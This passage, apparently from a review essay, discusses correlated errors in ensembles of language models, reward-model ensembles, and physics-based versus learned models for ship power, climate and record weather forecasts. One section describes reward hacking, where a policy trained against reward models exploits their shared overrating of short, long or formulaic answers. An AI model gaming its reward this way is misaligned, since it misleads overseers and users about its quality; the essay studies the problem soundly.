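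Votes have a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each model a hidden score on every yes-or-no question, and the model errs when its score falls below a threshold. The scores of any two models have correlation ρ. If every model has an error rate of ε, then even an unlimited number of them, combined in the best possible way, have an error rate of

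Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For 12 language models answering medical questions, the team estimated an average ρ of 0.55. At that correlation, models that are each right 80% of the time can't get below an error rate of 13%, however many of them vote. If ρ were 0.1, the limit would be 0.4%.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs of models agreed on 42% of such questions, compared with 13% for random picks among the wrong options. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

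More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. In the team's regression for the smaller group of models, two models of average accuracy from different companies share a wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points in that group and 7 in the larger one, where sharing a base architecture added another 8.

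Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially plausible, unrelated models will agree on it more often than if they picked at random. If the answer key is wrong, models that all give the right answer will seem to share an error.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and treated the difference from a person's rating as the error. The errors of models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make ten such models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true equivalent may be higher than 1.5, because people's ratings are imprecise too. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference enters every model's measured error equally, so it looks exactly like a mistake the models share.

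In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a majority vote overcomes such correlations. They gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. The vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

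The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 points more accurate than their average, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is true only in comparison with the best models. The vote's accuracy was still far below what independent errors would allow. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on 98% of questions. Equal weighting also lowered the vote's accuracy, because the weakest model, with 57.7% accuracy, counted as much as the strongest.

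At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The result is therefore weak evidence for the team's interpretation that the models collectively know the answers.

The same problem affects averages of numerical answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They formed teams of up to 30 copies of one model, which answered separately, and averaged each team's answers on a logarithmic scale.

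For the median model, 91% of the variance in error came from errors shared by all its answers to a problem. A team's 30 answers were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and combining them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Without the shared errors, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. If a model's guesses scatter around 3 million when the true value is 100 million, averaging 30 of them mostly gives a steadier estimate near 3 million.

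When members of teams of five copies of one model saw one another's answers and revised their own twice, the typical spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Combining five different models of similar accuracy helped more, giving 6.6% less error than teams of copies of a single model. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The study used no frontier models and turned off extended reasoning, so larger systems may behave differently.

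In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no ensemble that significantly outperformed a single fine-tuned GPT-4o at correcting learners' English, even when the other members had quite different architectures. They attribute this to similar error patterns, citing a rank correlation of 0.947 between the success rates of GPT-4o and a fine-tuned Llama model across 54 types of error. This correlation shows that both models do worse on the same types of error, but not that they fail on the same sentences, because two models could each correct half of all wrong verb tenses without correcting the same half.

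### Hard questions and shifted ones

Most of these results come from tests on hard questions, with no deliberate distribution shift. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Fortuna and Bertalanič compare familiar with unfamiliar data. The grammar study includes a mild shift, because one of its two test sets comes from a different collection of essays than the fine-tuning data. Its ensembles brought no significant gain on either set.

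The Colombian benchmark contains a few questions that resemble a shift over time. One of its ten hardest questions depends on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues believe is missing from the models' training data. Two others require a resolution that the prompt didn't include. On each of these three questions, at most one of the 15 models was right. When all the models lack the same fact, they are likely to fail on the same questions, and adding more models with the same gap won't supply the missing fact.

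### Choosing models that differ

A weaker model can improve an ensemble more than a stronger one if its mistakes differ from those of the existing members. Turkmen and colleagues build ensembles one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers give the most information about the right answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. They then use labelled examples to estimate which answer is most likely to be right for each pattern of votes.

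In one reported run on the medical questions, choosing by accuracy alone put four OpenAI models first. The information-based method chose two OpenAI models (83.1% and 82.2% accurate), then Qwen3 (77.4%), Kimi K2 (76.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.9%). Averaged over all runs, an ensemble of five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On general-knowledge questions, an ensemble of six models chosen this way had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

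These gains are small. The best model alone made errors on 16.9% of the medical questions in that run, so the five most accurate models together did about as well as the best one. Adding a model that gave different answers but was much less accurate did not help either. A rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised any overlap in answers selected a model with 66.0% accuracy as the second member, and the resulting ensembles levelled off at an error rate of about 17.3%.

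Other results suggest that such mixtures might help somewhat. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) tested five assistants from different companies on 500 everyday calculations. They found error correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65 and described the models as partly complementary.

For robustness, the main weakness of choosing members this way is its reliance on labelled examples, which Turkmen and colleagues took from the same datasets as their test questions. After a shift, a model that used to correct the others' mistakes may start to share them, and the experiments don't test for this.

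### Reward models and a shift caused by training

Training a language model against a reward model creates a distribution shift. Engineers first train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it predicts how good people will find an answer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from.

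The policy also moves towards the reward model's mistakes, because training rewards an overrated answer as much as a good one. This is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore argues that a reward model must both predict existing labels well and be reliable on the kinds of answer the policy will move towards during training.

The simplest form of this optimisation is to generate K answers and keep the one with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab show that, if the scores' errors have variance v and their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most

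√(2v ln K),

apart from any offset that affects all answers to the same prompt equally. Averaging ten reward models with an error correlation of 0.6 reduces v by 36% and this limit by 20%. Raising K from 32 to about 225 cancels the reduction.

Two studies from 2023 measured how much ensembles help. In one, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In place of human judgement, they used a larger model's scores as the "true" quality of each answer. They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

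Suppose three reward models score one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. Choosing by the mean selects the second answer, by 6 to 5. Choosing by the lowest score selects the first, by 5 to 1, as does adding a large enough penalty for disagreement. These cautious rules work if at least one model gives the bad answer a low score, but if all three overrate it, it is selected under every rule.

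When Coste and colleagues chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% over a single reward model. The gain was about 75% when they made a quarter of the training labels wrong to roughly imitate disagreement between human raters. With these wrong labels, quality still started to fall as the search grew under the plain mean, but not under the cautious rules. When the team trained the policy by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving far from the original policy.

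Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and found a clearer limit. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on familiar data. But as the policy trained, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank its answers, especially models from different pretraining runs.

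Ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and both worked better than single reward models. But neither kind of ensemble stopped reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, and chatbots overused formulaic answers. All the reward models tended to overrate such answers, so training could exploit this shared error even when the models disagreed more in other respects.

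Pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute, and much later work has looked for ways to make members differ with less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers limited overoptimisation about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each member a small set of extra weights worked better than giving each a separate output layer. However, these members still share one pretrained network, which Eisenstein and colleagues had identified as a source of common errors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training the policy against the set of plausible reward functions that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

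Afrin and Shihab's own tests suggest that the benefit of reward ensembles is real but modest. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, although the team measured errors against another model, whose own mistakes would count as errors shared by all four. In another test, a small language model generated 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Ensembles of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). They also overstated the quality of their choices less.

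No other method of combining the scores, including taking the lowest, picked significantly better answers than the plain mean. That seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' results, but a search over 32 answers optimizes the scores much less strongly than a search over thousands. The small model also got only 3% of its answers right, which left few chances to detect a difference between the methods.

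### What makes errors differ

Eisenstein and colleagues' results favour separate pretraining over separate fine-tuning. The evidence for using models from different developers is less consistent. Turkmen and colleagues found correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families on the medical questions. On Fermi problems, correlations within a family were not distinguishably higher than those between families.

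Models with very different architectures can make less similar errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared several kinds of model trained on the same data. On small photographs, the errors of convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model, while the errors of two methods based on decision trees were strongly correlated with each other. Correlations were more widespread among fine-tuned language models, which all use the transformer architecture. In Abe and colleagues' experiments, though, mixing architectures trained on the same images added no robustness beyond the gain in ordinary accuracy.

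Giving ensemble members different inputs helps if those inputs carry different information. When Li and colleagues trained eight house-price models and removed a different input from each, the errors remained moderately to strongly correlated, probably because the models still shared most of their inputs. Yeo and colleagues' cross-domain ensembles changed the whole image for each member and kept an advantage under distortion. Training on different data can also help, as when engineers combine the original CLIP with a fine-tuned version.

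The correlation between members' errors can rise or fall under a shift, depending on which part of the error grows. In an invented example, two shifts each triple the error variance of a single model.

| Data | Shared variance | Each model's own variance | Correlation | Variance for one model | Variance for the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Shift that misleads all models alike | 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 12 | 9.3 |
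| Shift that affects each model differently | 1 | 11 | 0.08 | 12 | 2.1 |

The ensemble barely improves on a single model under the shift that misleads all its members alike, but it removes most of the error under the other. To find out which case applies, researchers would have to test the same models on familiar and shifted data, with correct answers for both, and estimate the variance of the shared error separately from that of the models' own errors. An increase in disagreement, such as Zamyatin and colleagues found on corrupted images, shows that the models' own errors have grown, but the shared error may have grown as much or more. A fall in correlation can also mislead. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that noisier models have less correlated errors even if their shared error is as large as before.

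For multiple-choice questions, the comparison also has to control for difficulty, because models can make the same errors on hard questions even without a distribution shift. One could ask language models about court rulings from before and after their training data ends, using people who had studied all the rulings to match the two sets of questions for difficulty. One could then compare how often the models chose the same wrong answer in each set.

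## Physical equations and learned models: ships, climate and record weather

For some tasks, an equation can supply knowledge that every member of an ensemble lacks. The physical laws governing air and water stay the same when the weather changes, so a system that includes them has knowledge that its training data may lack. But the equations are rarely complete in practice, because nobody can measure everything that affects a ship or compute the behaviour of every cloud. This makes ships and weather a harder test of explicit rules than adding digits, where the rule is exact.

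### Predicting a ship's engine power

The amount of fuel a cargo ship needs for a voyage depends on how much power its engine delivers. Malinin and colleagues used four years of minute-by-minute readings from one ship to predict that power. The inputs include the ship's speed, its draught (how deep it sits in the water), the time since its last hull cleaning and the weather. The training set has about 531,000 records.

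Even that many records can lack examples of fast sailing in rough seas, because captains slow down in bad weather. Suppose a ship uses 6,000 kW at 14 knots in calm seas and 4,000 kW at 10 knots in rough seas. A network could fit both cases from speed alone, adding 500 kW for each extra knot, and would then predict 6,000 kW for 14 knots in rough seas. A naval engineer knows that power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so the ship would need only about 2,200 kW at 10 knots in calm seas, and the rough sea must account for the other 1,800 kW. If rough seas add the same amount at 14 knots, the ship needs about 7,800 kW.

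The team compared three kinds of neural network with a symbolic model from DeepSea, a company that optimises ships' routes. One network was ordinary, one used Monte Carlo dropout and one used variational inference. The team also built a ten-member ensemble of each of the four models.

The real test data contain measured power. Their shifted part differs from the training data in wind speed and in when it was recorded. Wind speed stands in for unmeasured features of the sea, and over time marine growth builds up on the hull and sensors drift. In the synthetic data, the team's physical model of a ship calculates the power, and one synthetic set covers common and rare combinations of conditions equally.

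The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, in kW.

| Model | Real, familiar | Real, shifted | Synthetic, familiar | Synthetic, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1,296 | 1,985 | 1,084 | 1,487 |
| Variational network | 1,255 | 1,916 | 1,072 | 1,458 |
| Symbolic model | 1,403 | 2,366 | 1,120 | 1,213 |
| Ten ordinary networks | 1,264 | 1,928 | 1,076 | 1,427 |
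| Ten variational networks | 1,243 | 1,895 | 1,069 | 1,446 |
| Ten symbolic models | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,117 | 1,204 |

The symbolic model degrades the most on the real data but the least on the synthetic data. On the real data, the shift adds 963 kW to its error and 661 kW to the variational network's. On the synthetic data, moving from familiar conditions to all combinations adds 93 kW to the symbolic model's error and 386 kW to the network's.

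The kind of shift probably explains much of this. In the synthetic data, the relation between conditions and power never changes, and only the combinations of conditions are new. At sea, a fouled hull needs more power at the same speed, so the relation changes in ways that the inputs only partly capture. Getting the effects of speed and wind right does not make a formula more robust to that change. The symbolic model was also the least accurate on familiar real data, so its simplicity made it less accurate even without a shift.

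Using ensembles instead of single models hardly changes the gap between the symbolic model and the variational network. On the shifted real data, the symbolic model's error is higher by 450 kW for single models and 446 kW for ensembles. On all synthetic combinations, its error is lower by 245 kW for single models and 242 kW for ensembles.

Averaging improved the uncertainty estimates more than the accuracy. For the symbolic model, an ensemble of ten cut the area under the error-retention curve on real data by 23%, but cut RMSE on shifted data by only 1%. On all synthetic combinations, the ensemble of ordinary networks had larger errors than the ensemble of symbolic models, but its uncertainty estimates were a better guide to those errors, and its area was slightly smaller (4.20 against 4.41, in units of 10⁵ kW²).

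Malinin and colleagues judge that the variational ensemble strikes the best overall balance, but this is less obvious for route planning. Planning software searches through speeds and routes that captains have not tried, and it may pick one because the network underestimates the power it needs. The test on all combinations is therefore closer to route planning than a test on past voyages is.

### When a physical model supplies the answers

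The symbolic model's lead on all combinations may show only that its equations resemble those of the physical model that labelled the data.

The results rule out the simplest version of this worry, that the symbolic model is a copy of the physical model that generated the labels. That physical model labelled all three synthetic sets, so a copy of it would have had the lowest error on each, but the symbolic model had the highest error of any single model on two of them.

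A partial overlap is harder to exclude. Suppose the symbolic model has roughly the right form but leaves out some details. With plenty of examples, a flexible network can learn those details and do better. Where examples are missing, the network has to extrapolate without a known form, so the symbolic model has the advantage because of its borrowed form. The table shows this pattern, which would appear whether or not the shared equations describe real ships accurately.

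Testing on labels from an independently written ship model, with different equations, could help separate the two explanations. If the symbolic model still did better, shared formulas would be a less likely cause. Measurements from a real ship in unusual conditions would be better still, but collecting them could mean sailing fast into a storm, which is dangerous. The study is good evidence that networks extrapolate badly to new combinations of conditions, since their error rose by more than a third, but weaker evidence that this symbolic model would do better at sea.

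### How a hybrid climate model works

Climate scientists have a similar problem on a larger scale. They need to predict conditions that no instrument has recorded, and they know some of the governing equations very well. A hybrid climate model uses those equations for large-scale motion and a neural network for much of the rest:

1. The model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and stores the temperature, wind and humidity of each.
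2. The dynamical core, a program that solves the equations of fluid motion, computes how air will move between cells during the next time step.
3. A neural network estimates the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as convection and turbulence.
4. The model adds both sets of changes and repeats the procedure from the new state.

A conventional climate model uses hand-tuned formulas, called parameterisations, in step 3. Researchers hope that a hybrid's core will remain valid in a warmer climate, but the network may not, because it has learned how clouds behave in the climate of its training data.

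Repeating the steps also creates a distribution shift, because the network's output becomes part of its next input. With a time step of 20 minutes, an error of 0.01 degrees that always has the same sign adds up to 0.72 degrees in a day unless other processes oppose it. The network's input then describes an atmosphere slightly unlike any in its training data, and its errors may grow.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, tested how serious this is. They trained networks to imitate a detailed cloud model that needs too much computing power for long climate simulations. The training data came from about seven years of simulation with sea temperatures close to today's. In an earlier public competition, hundreds of teams had beaten a strong existing network at this task on stored data. Lin and colleagues adapted the five winning teams' architectures, added the existing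 network, trained 90 models in all and ran them inside a climate model.

Several quite different architectures reproducibly produced stable simulations, which the field had struggled to achieve. But success on stored data did not reliably predict success in the running model. Giving the networks more input variables improved every architecture on stored data. Once the networks were coupled to the climate model, the effect depended on the architecture, and a change that reduced one model's drift could make another unstable.

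The architectures also had very similar errors, such as too little water vapour over the tropics, so an ensemble of them would probably keep most of those errors. The experiments show that such hybrids can run stably with today's sea temperatures, but not how they would respond to warmer ones.

### NeuralGCM over warmer oceans

NeuralGCM, a hybrid atmosphere model, has undergone that harder test. It was trained on data from 2001 to 2018, using satellite measurements of rain and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. It takes sea temperatures as an input. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) raised those temperatures everywhere by up to 4 degrees and compared the response with that of seven conventional climate models. They treat rises of 3 and 4 degrees as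 outside the training distribution, because natural variation in sea temperature rarely exceeds 2 degrees in most regions.

They ran three 36-year simulations at each of two warming levels, and twenty simulations of one year at each of four levels. The table gives the average change per degree of ocean warming.

| Model and ocean warming | Warming of air near the surface | Increase in rain and snow |
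|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, 4 degrees | 1.05 degrees | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, 2 degrees | 0.97 degrees | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, 4 degrees | 0.75 degrees | 4.1% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, 1 degree | 1.01 degrees | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, 3 degrees | 0.89 degrees | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, 4 degrees | 0.89 degrees | 3.7% |

The global figures are of the right size, and NeuralGCM does not break down when the oceans warm by 4 degrees. But its response weakens as the oceans get warmer. In the long simulations, the air warms by 1.9 degrees when the oceans warm by 2, but by only 3.0 degrees when they warm by 4, compared with 4.2 degrees in the conventional models.

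Chen and colleagues summarise the long runs by their average, 0.86 degrees per degree, which hides this decline. They attribute NeuralGCM's weaker warming to its lack of land feedbacks. That may explain a low response in general, but those feedbacks are also missing at 2 degrees of warming, so their absence doesn't obviously explain why the response falls.

The errors are larger in the wind patterns. In the conventional models, the jet in each hemisphere, a band of fast westerly winds, moves 0.38 degrees of latitude towards the pole per degree of warming. NeuralGCM's northern jet does not move significantly, and its southern jet moves 0.64 degrees towards the equator instead. NeuralGCM also fails to reproduce the weakening of the tropical circulation, probably because its learned treatment of convection doesn't extend to the warmer climate.

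NeuralGCM also cools the air high above the tropics much too strongly when the oceans warm. In the training years, the surface warmed while the stratosphere cooled, but rising carbon dioxide and changes in ozone mainly caused that cooling, and NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input. Chen and colleagues think it learned to associate a warm surface with a cold stratosphere and applied that association in an experiment where only the oceans had changed. An image network that mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel makes a similar error. The correlation between NeuralGCM's pattern of warming and that of the conventional models is 0.62 up to a height of about 16 km, and 0.39 when the air above that is included.

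A physics core therefore doesn't stop the learned part's errors from spreading. The false cooling comes with changes in the circulation, and the core moves air correctly for whatever temperatures it has. Training did little to prevent such errors at these heights, since it compared only four stratospheric levels with real data.

Milder shifts cause smaller losses. Chen and colleagues also tested four-day forecasts of winter storms over the North Pacific. NeuralGCM's error, relative to natural variation, was 0.38 for storms from 1979 to 2020, which include its training years, and 0.45 for storms from 1979 to 2000 alone.

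The warming test supports only limited conclusions about design, for two reasons. There are no observations of a world with oceans 4 degrees warmer, so the standard for comparison is the conventional models, which have their own biases. The study also includes no purely learned model under the same warming. Chen and colleagues suggest that the dynamical core helps NeuralGCM generalise. This is plausible given how well the global averages hold up, but measuring the core's contribution would require a comparison with and without it.

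### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters already face unfamiliar conditions, because a local record is broken somewhere almost every day. They can also compare purely learned models with physical ones. The learned models learn directly from decades of past weather, run far faster than physical simulations and often have lower average errors.

To find out whether a learned weather model can predict unprecedented events, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data, retrained the model, and tested it on tropical cyclones stronger than any left in the data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that FourCastNet forecasts such cyclones substantially better when its training data include similar ones. They also cite a more encouraging case, in which GraphCast,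 another learned model, predicted the unprecedented 2024 rainfall in Dubai well, possibly because it had learned from similar events in other regions.

To get evidence from more than a few famous events, Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for every land point outside Antarctica and every calendar month. They then collected all cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can produce thousands of them by covering many neighbouring points.

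Over all cases in 2020, three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, usually had lower errors than HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For record-breaking weather, HRES had lower errors at almost every forecast range. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They also forecast too few records.

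Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in HRES have no such limit. If this is right, it is strong evidence for physical equations, because the learned models would fail in the conditions where a warning matters most. Several papers later in 2026 questioned how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the test.

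### Judging only the days when a record fell

Suppose the temperature peaks at 40 degrees on ten of 100 similar days and at 34 on the other 90, and nobody can tell in advance which days will be hotter. The old record is 38. The table compares four forecasters by their expected RMSE in degrees.

| Forecast | All 100 days | The ten record days |
|---|---|---|
| 34.6 every day, the average outcome | 1.8 | 5.4 |
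| 40 on 10 random days, 34 on the rest | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 40 on 50 random days, 34 on the rest | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 40 every day | 5.7 | 0 |

None of these forecasters knows which days will be hot. But on the record days, the one who always predicts 40 gets a perfect score, and the one who predicts 40 half the time beats the one who predicts the average. A test restricted to record days ignores false alarms, so it rewards forecasting records often. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that when a test includes only outcomes above a threshold, the forecast with the lowest squared error is the average of those outcomes. In this example that average is 40 degrees, however unlikely a 40-degree day is.

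This matters because many learned models train on squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. A model with perfectly accurate odds would output 34.6 degrees in this example and never forecast a record. Its error would also grow with the size of the record, from 5.4 degrees for an outcome of 40 to 7.4 degrees for 42. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that growing underprediction therefore does not prove a cap, because an ideal forecast of the average would show it too.

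Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, add that HRES forecasts one physically possible course of the weather, so its forecasts do not shrink towards the average. They argue that selecting cases where a record was observed favours HRES for this reason.

The example suggests that this explanation is incomplete. A forecaster who picks outcomes at random, each with the right frequency, does slightly worse on the record days than one who predicts the average. To do better without any information about when extremes will come, a forecaster would have to predict 40 on more than 19 of the 100 days, almost twice as often as it occurs. So if HRES beats an ideal average on records, its forecasts must either include extremes too often or contain some information about when they will come.

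Biegert and colleagues found evidence for the first possibility when they compared HRES with three learned models on the same forecasts for 2022. HRES predicted records more often than the learned models did. On the scores that count false alarms, these made up most of HRES's penalty, while misses made up most of the penalty for the learned models. Differences in calibration explained most of the differences in score, and differences in the ability to tell record days from other days explained little.

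They also found that the ranking changes with the score. HRES tended to do best on observed records only, and the learned models generally did best on scores that cover all cases but give more weight to extremes. The second kind of score is also biased. One version favours cautious forecasts because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. If the record is 38 degrees, a forecast of 36 gets 4 penalty points when the temperature reaches 40, while a forecast of 40 gets 12 when it reaches only 36. Zhang is first author of the April study and a co-author of this paper, so the disagreement is less of a dispute between rival groups than the titles suggest.

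Zhang and colleagues addressed the dilemma in the April study with two further tests. They compared how well each model balanced misses against false alarms, and HRES did better. They also kept only the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, so that the selection no longer depended on the outcome, and HRES still had the lower error.

### Which temperature counts as true

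The result of that further test depends on which estimate of the actual temperature is used. No instrument measures temperature at every point on a global grid, so researchers use reconstructions. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere's state from which ECMWF's forecasts start. This is standard practice, and it avoids penalising a model for differences between the two reconstructions. They also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis.

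The reconstructions often differ on which cases are records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Part of the difference arises because the operational analysis represents mountains in more detail.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the April comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and changed only the reference data. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three learned models had lower errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES was best when the operational analysis was the reference. For heat, the reversal also occurred in cases where both kinds of model had forecast a record, so selection by outcome can't be its cause.

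The wind result was more robust, because HRES had lower errors on observed wind records with every combination of references and at every forecast range the team tested. Some of that advantage may still come from judging only observed records, since the learned models did better against ERA5 on records that both models forecast. The April study is therefore still reasonable evidence that these learned models underestimate record winds, but it doesn't settle whether HRES is better at record temperatures.

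### Forecasts that state probabilities

In the example with 100 days, a forecaster who can state probabilities can simply give 40 degrees a 10% chance every day. The Brier score, averaged over all days, is 0.09 for this forecast, 0.10 for ruling out a record every day and 0.90 for predicting one with certainty every day. Because every day counts, exaggerating the risk no longer improves the score.

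Newer learned models produce such forecasts by generating many possible ways the weather could develop. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the ECMWF ensemble, a set of 50 runs of the physical model. They also tested a corrected version of that ensemble, with its average and spread adjusted at each location based on past errors. The table gives results for record heat in 2022, with the operational analysis as the reference.

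| System | Improvement in Brier score over the physical ensemble, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | none | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

In over a third of cases of record heat, none of the physical ensemble's runs was hot enough. A simple statistical correction removed most of these misses, so the main fault was that the runs were too cool and too similar, not that the ensemble was unable to represent such heat. However, the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, while the learned models forecast them at close to the right rate.

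The results here also depend on the reference data. Both learned models had adapted to the operational analysis during training, and their advantage was inconsistent against ERA5, where the physical ensemble had the better Brier score on records for forecasts three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which provide a more convincing test because neither learned model had trained on them directly. WeatherNext 2 again did better than the physical ensemble, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen did better by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than those in the table.

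Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind, with four learned systems. Their main score applies the idea of the Brier score to every temperature beyond the record and adds up the results,

score = ∫ (P(T > z) − o(z))² dz, taken over all z above the record,

where P(T > z) is the forecast probability that the temperature T exceeds z, and o(z) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For cold, the score uses temperatures below the old minimum. Two days ahead and with ERA5 as the reference, the learned systems improved on the physical ensemble by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. For wind, three of them improved on it by 16% to 19%, but GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, the gains for heat shrank to between 2% and 10%.

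The team also moved the threshold further beyond the record to test whether the learned systems would collapse there. For heat, their advantage grew to between 55% and 62% at the most distant threshold, whereas a hard cap on their predictions would have shrunk it. However, temperatures passed that threshold in only 28 cases, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physical ensemble also predicted about eight times as many exceedances at that threshold as occurred in ERA5, so much of the learned systems' lead came from the physical ensemble's false alarms. Part of that surplus may arise because the physical model's climate differs from that of the reconstruction that supplied the records.

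For heat at the record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record was set. When a record was set, its forecasts scored 3% worse than the physical ensemble's on a measure of the whole forecast. Avoiding false alarms matters in forecasting rare events, since people stop heeding warnings that rarely come true, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast an extreme event that does occur. The evidence on cold is more direct. When cold far beyond the old record occurred, WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half the physical ensemble's.

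A local record is also an imperfect test of extrapolation. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole globe has learned from both. Sun's team used a cleaner test by removing strong events from the training data. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a learned system can be better than a physical one at most local records and still fail on a storm unlike any in its training data.

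Hybrids play almost no part in this dispute. Zhang and colleagues recommend them to combine the accuracy of learned models with the reach of physical ones, but the main comparisons are between physical and learned models. The hybrid NeuralGCM, for example, doesn't output the temperature two metres above the ground, which is used to measure heat records. Zhang and colleagues also suggest keeping the learned model and adding extreme events from physical simulations to its training data. That would move physical knowledge from the design into the data, as advocates of a better-trained single model would prefer.

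### Samples of weather and samples of models

"Ensemble" has a different meaning in meteorology, so the success of these forecasts does not necessarily support ensembles of separately trained models. The atmosphere is chaotic, and tiny differences in today's weather grow into large ones within days. A weather ensemble samples the futures that could follow. The ECMWF ensemble does this by starting one physical model from slightly different states. A diffusion model such as GenCast-mini does it by feeding different random noise to one trained network. A deep ensemble, by contrast, samples different models that could be learned from the same data.

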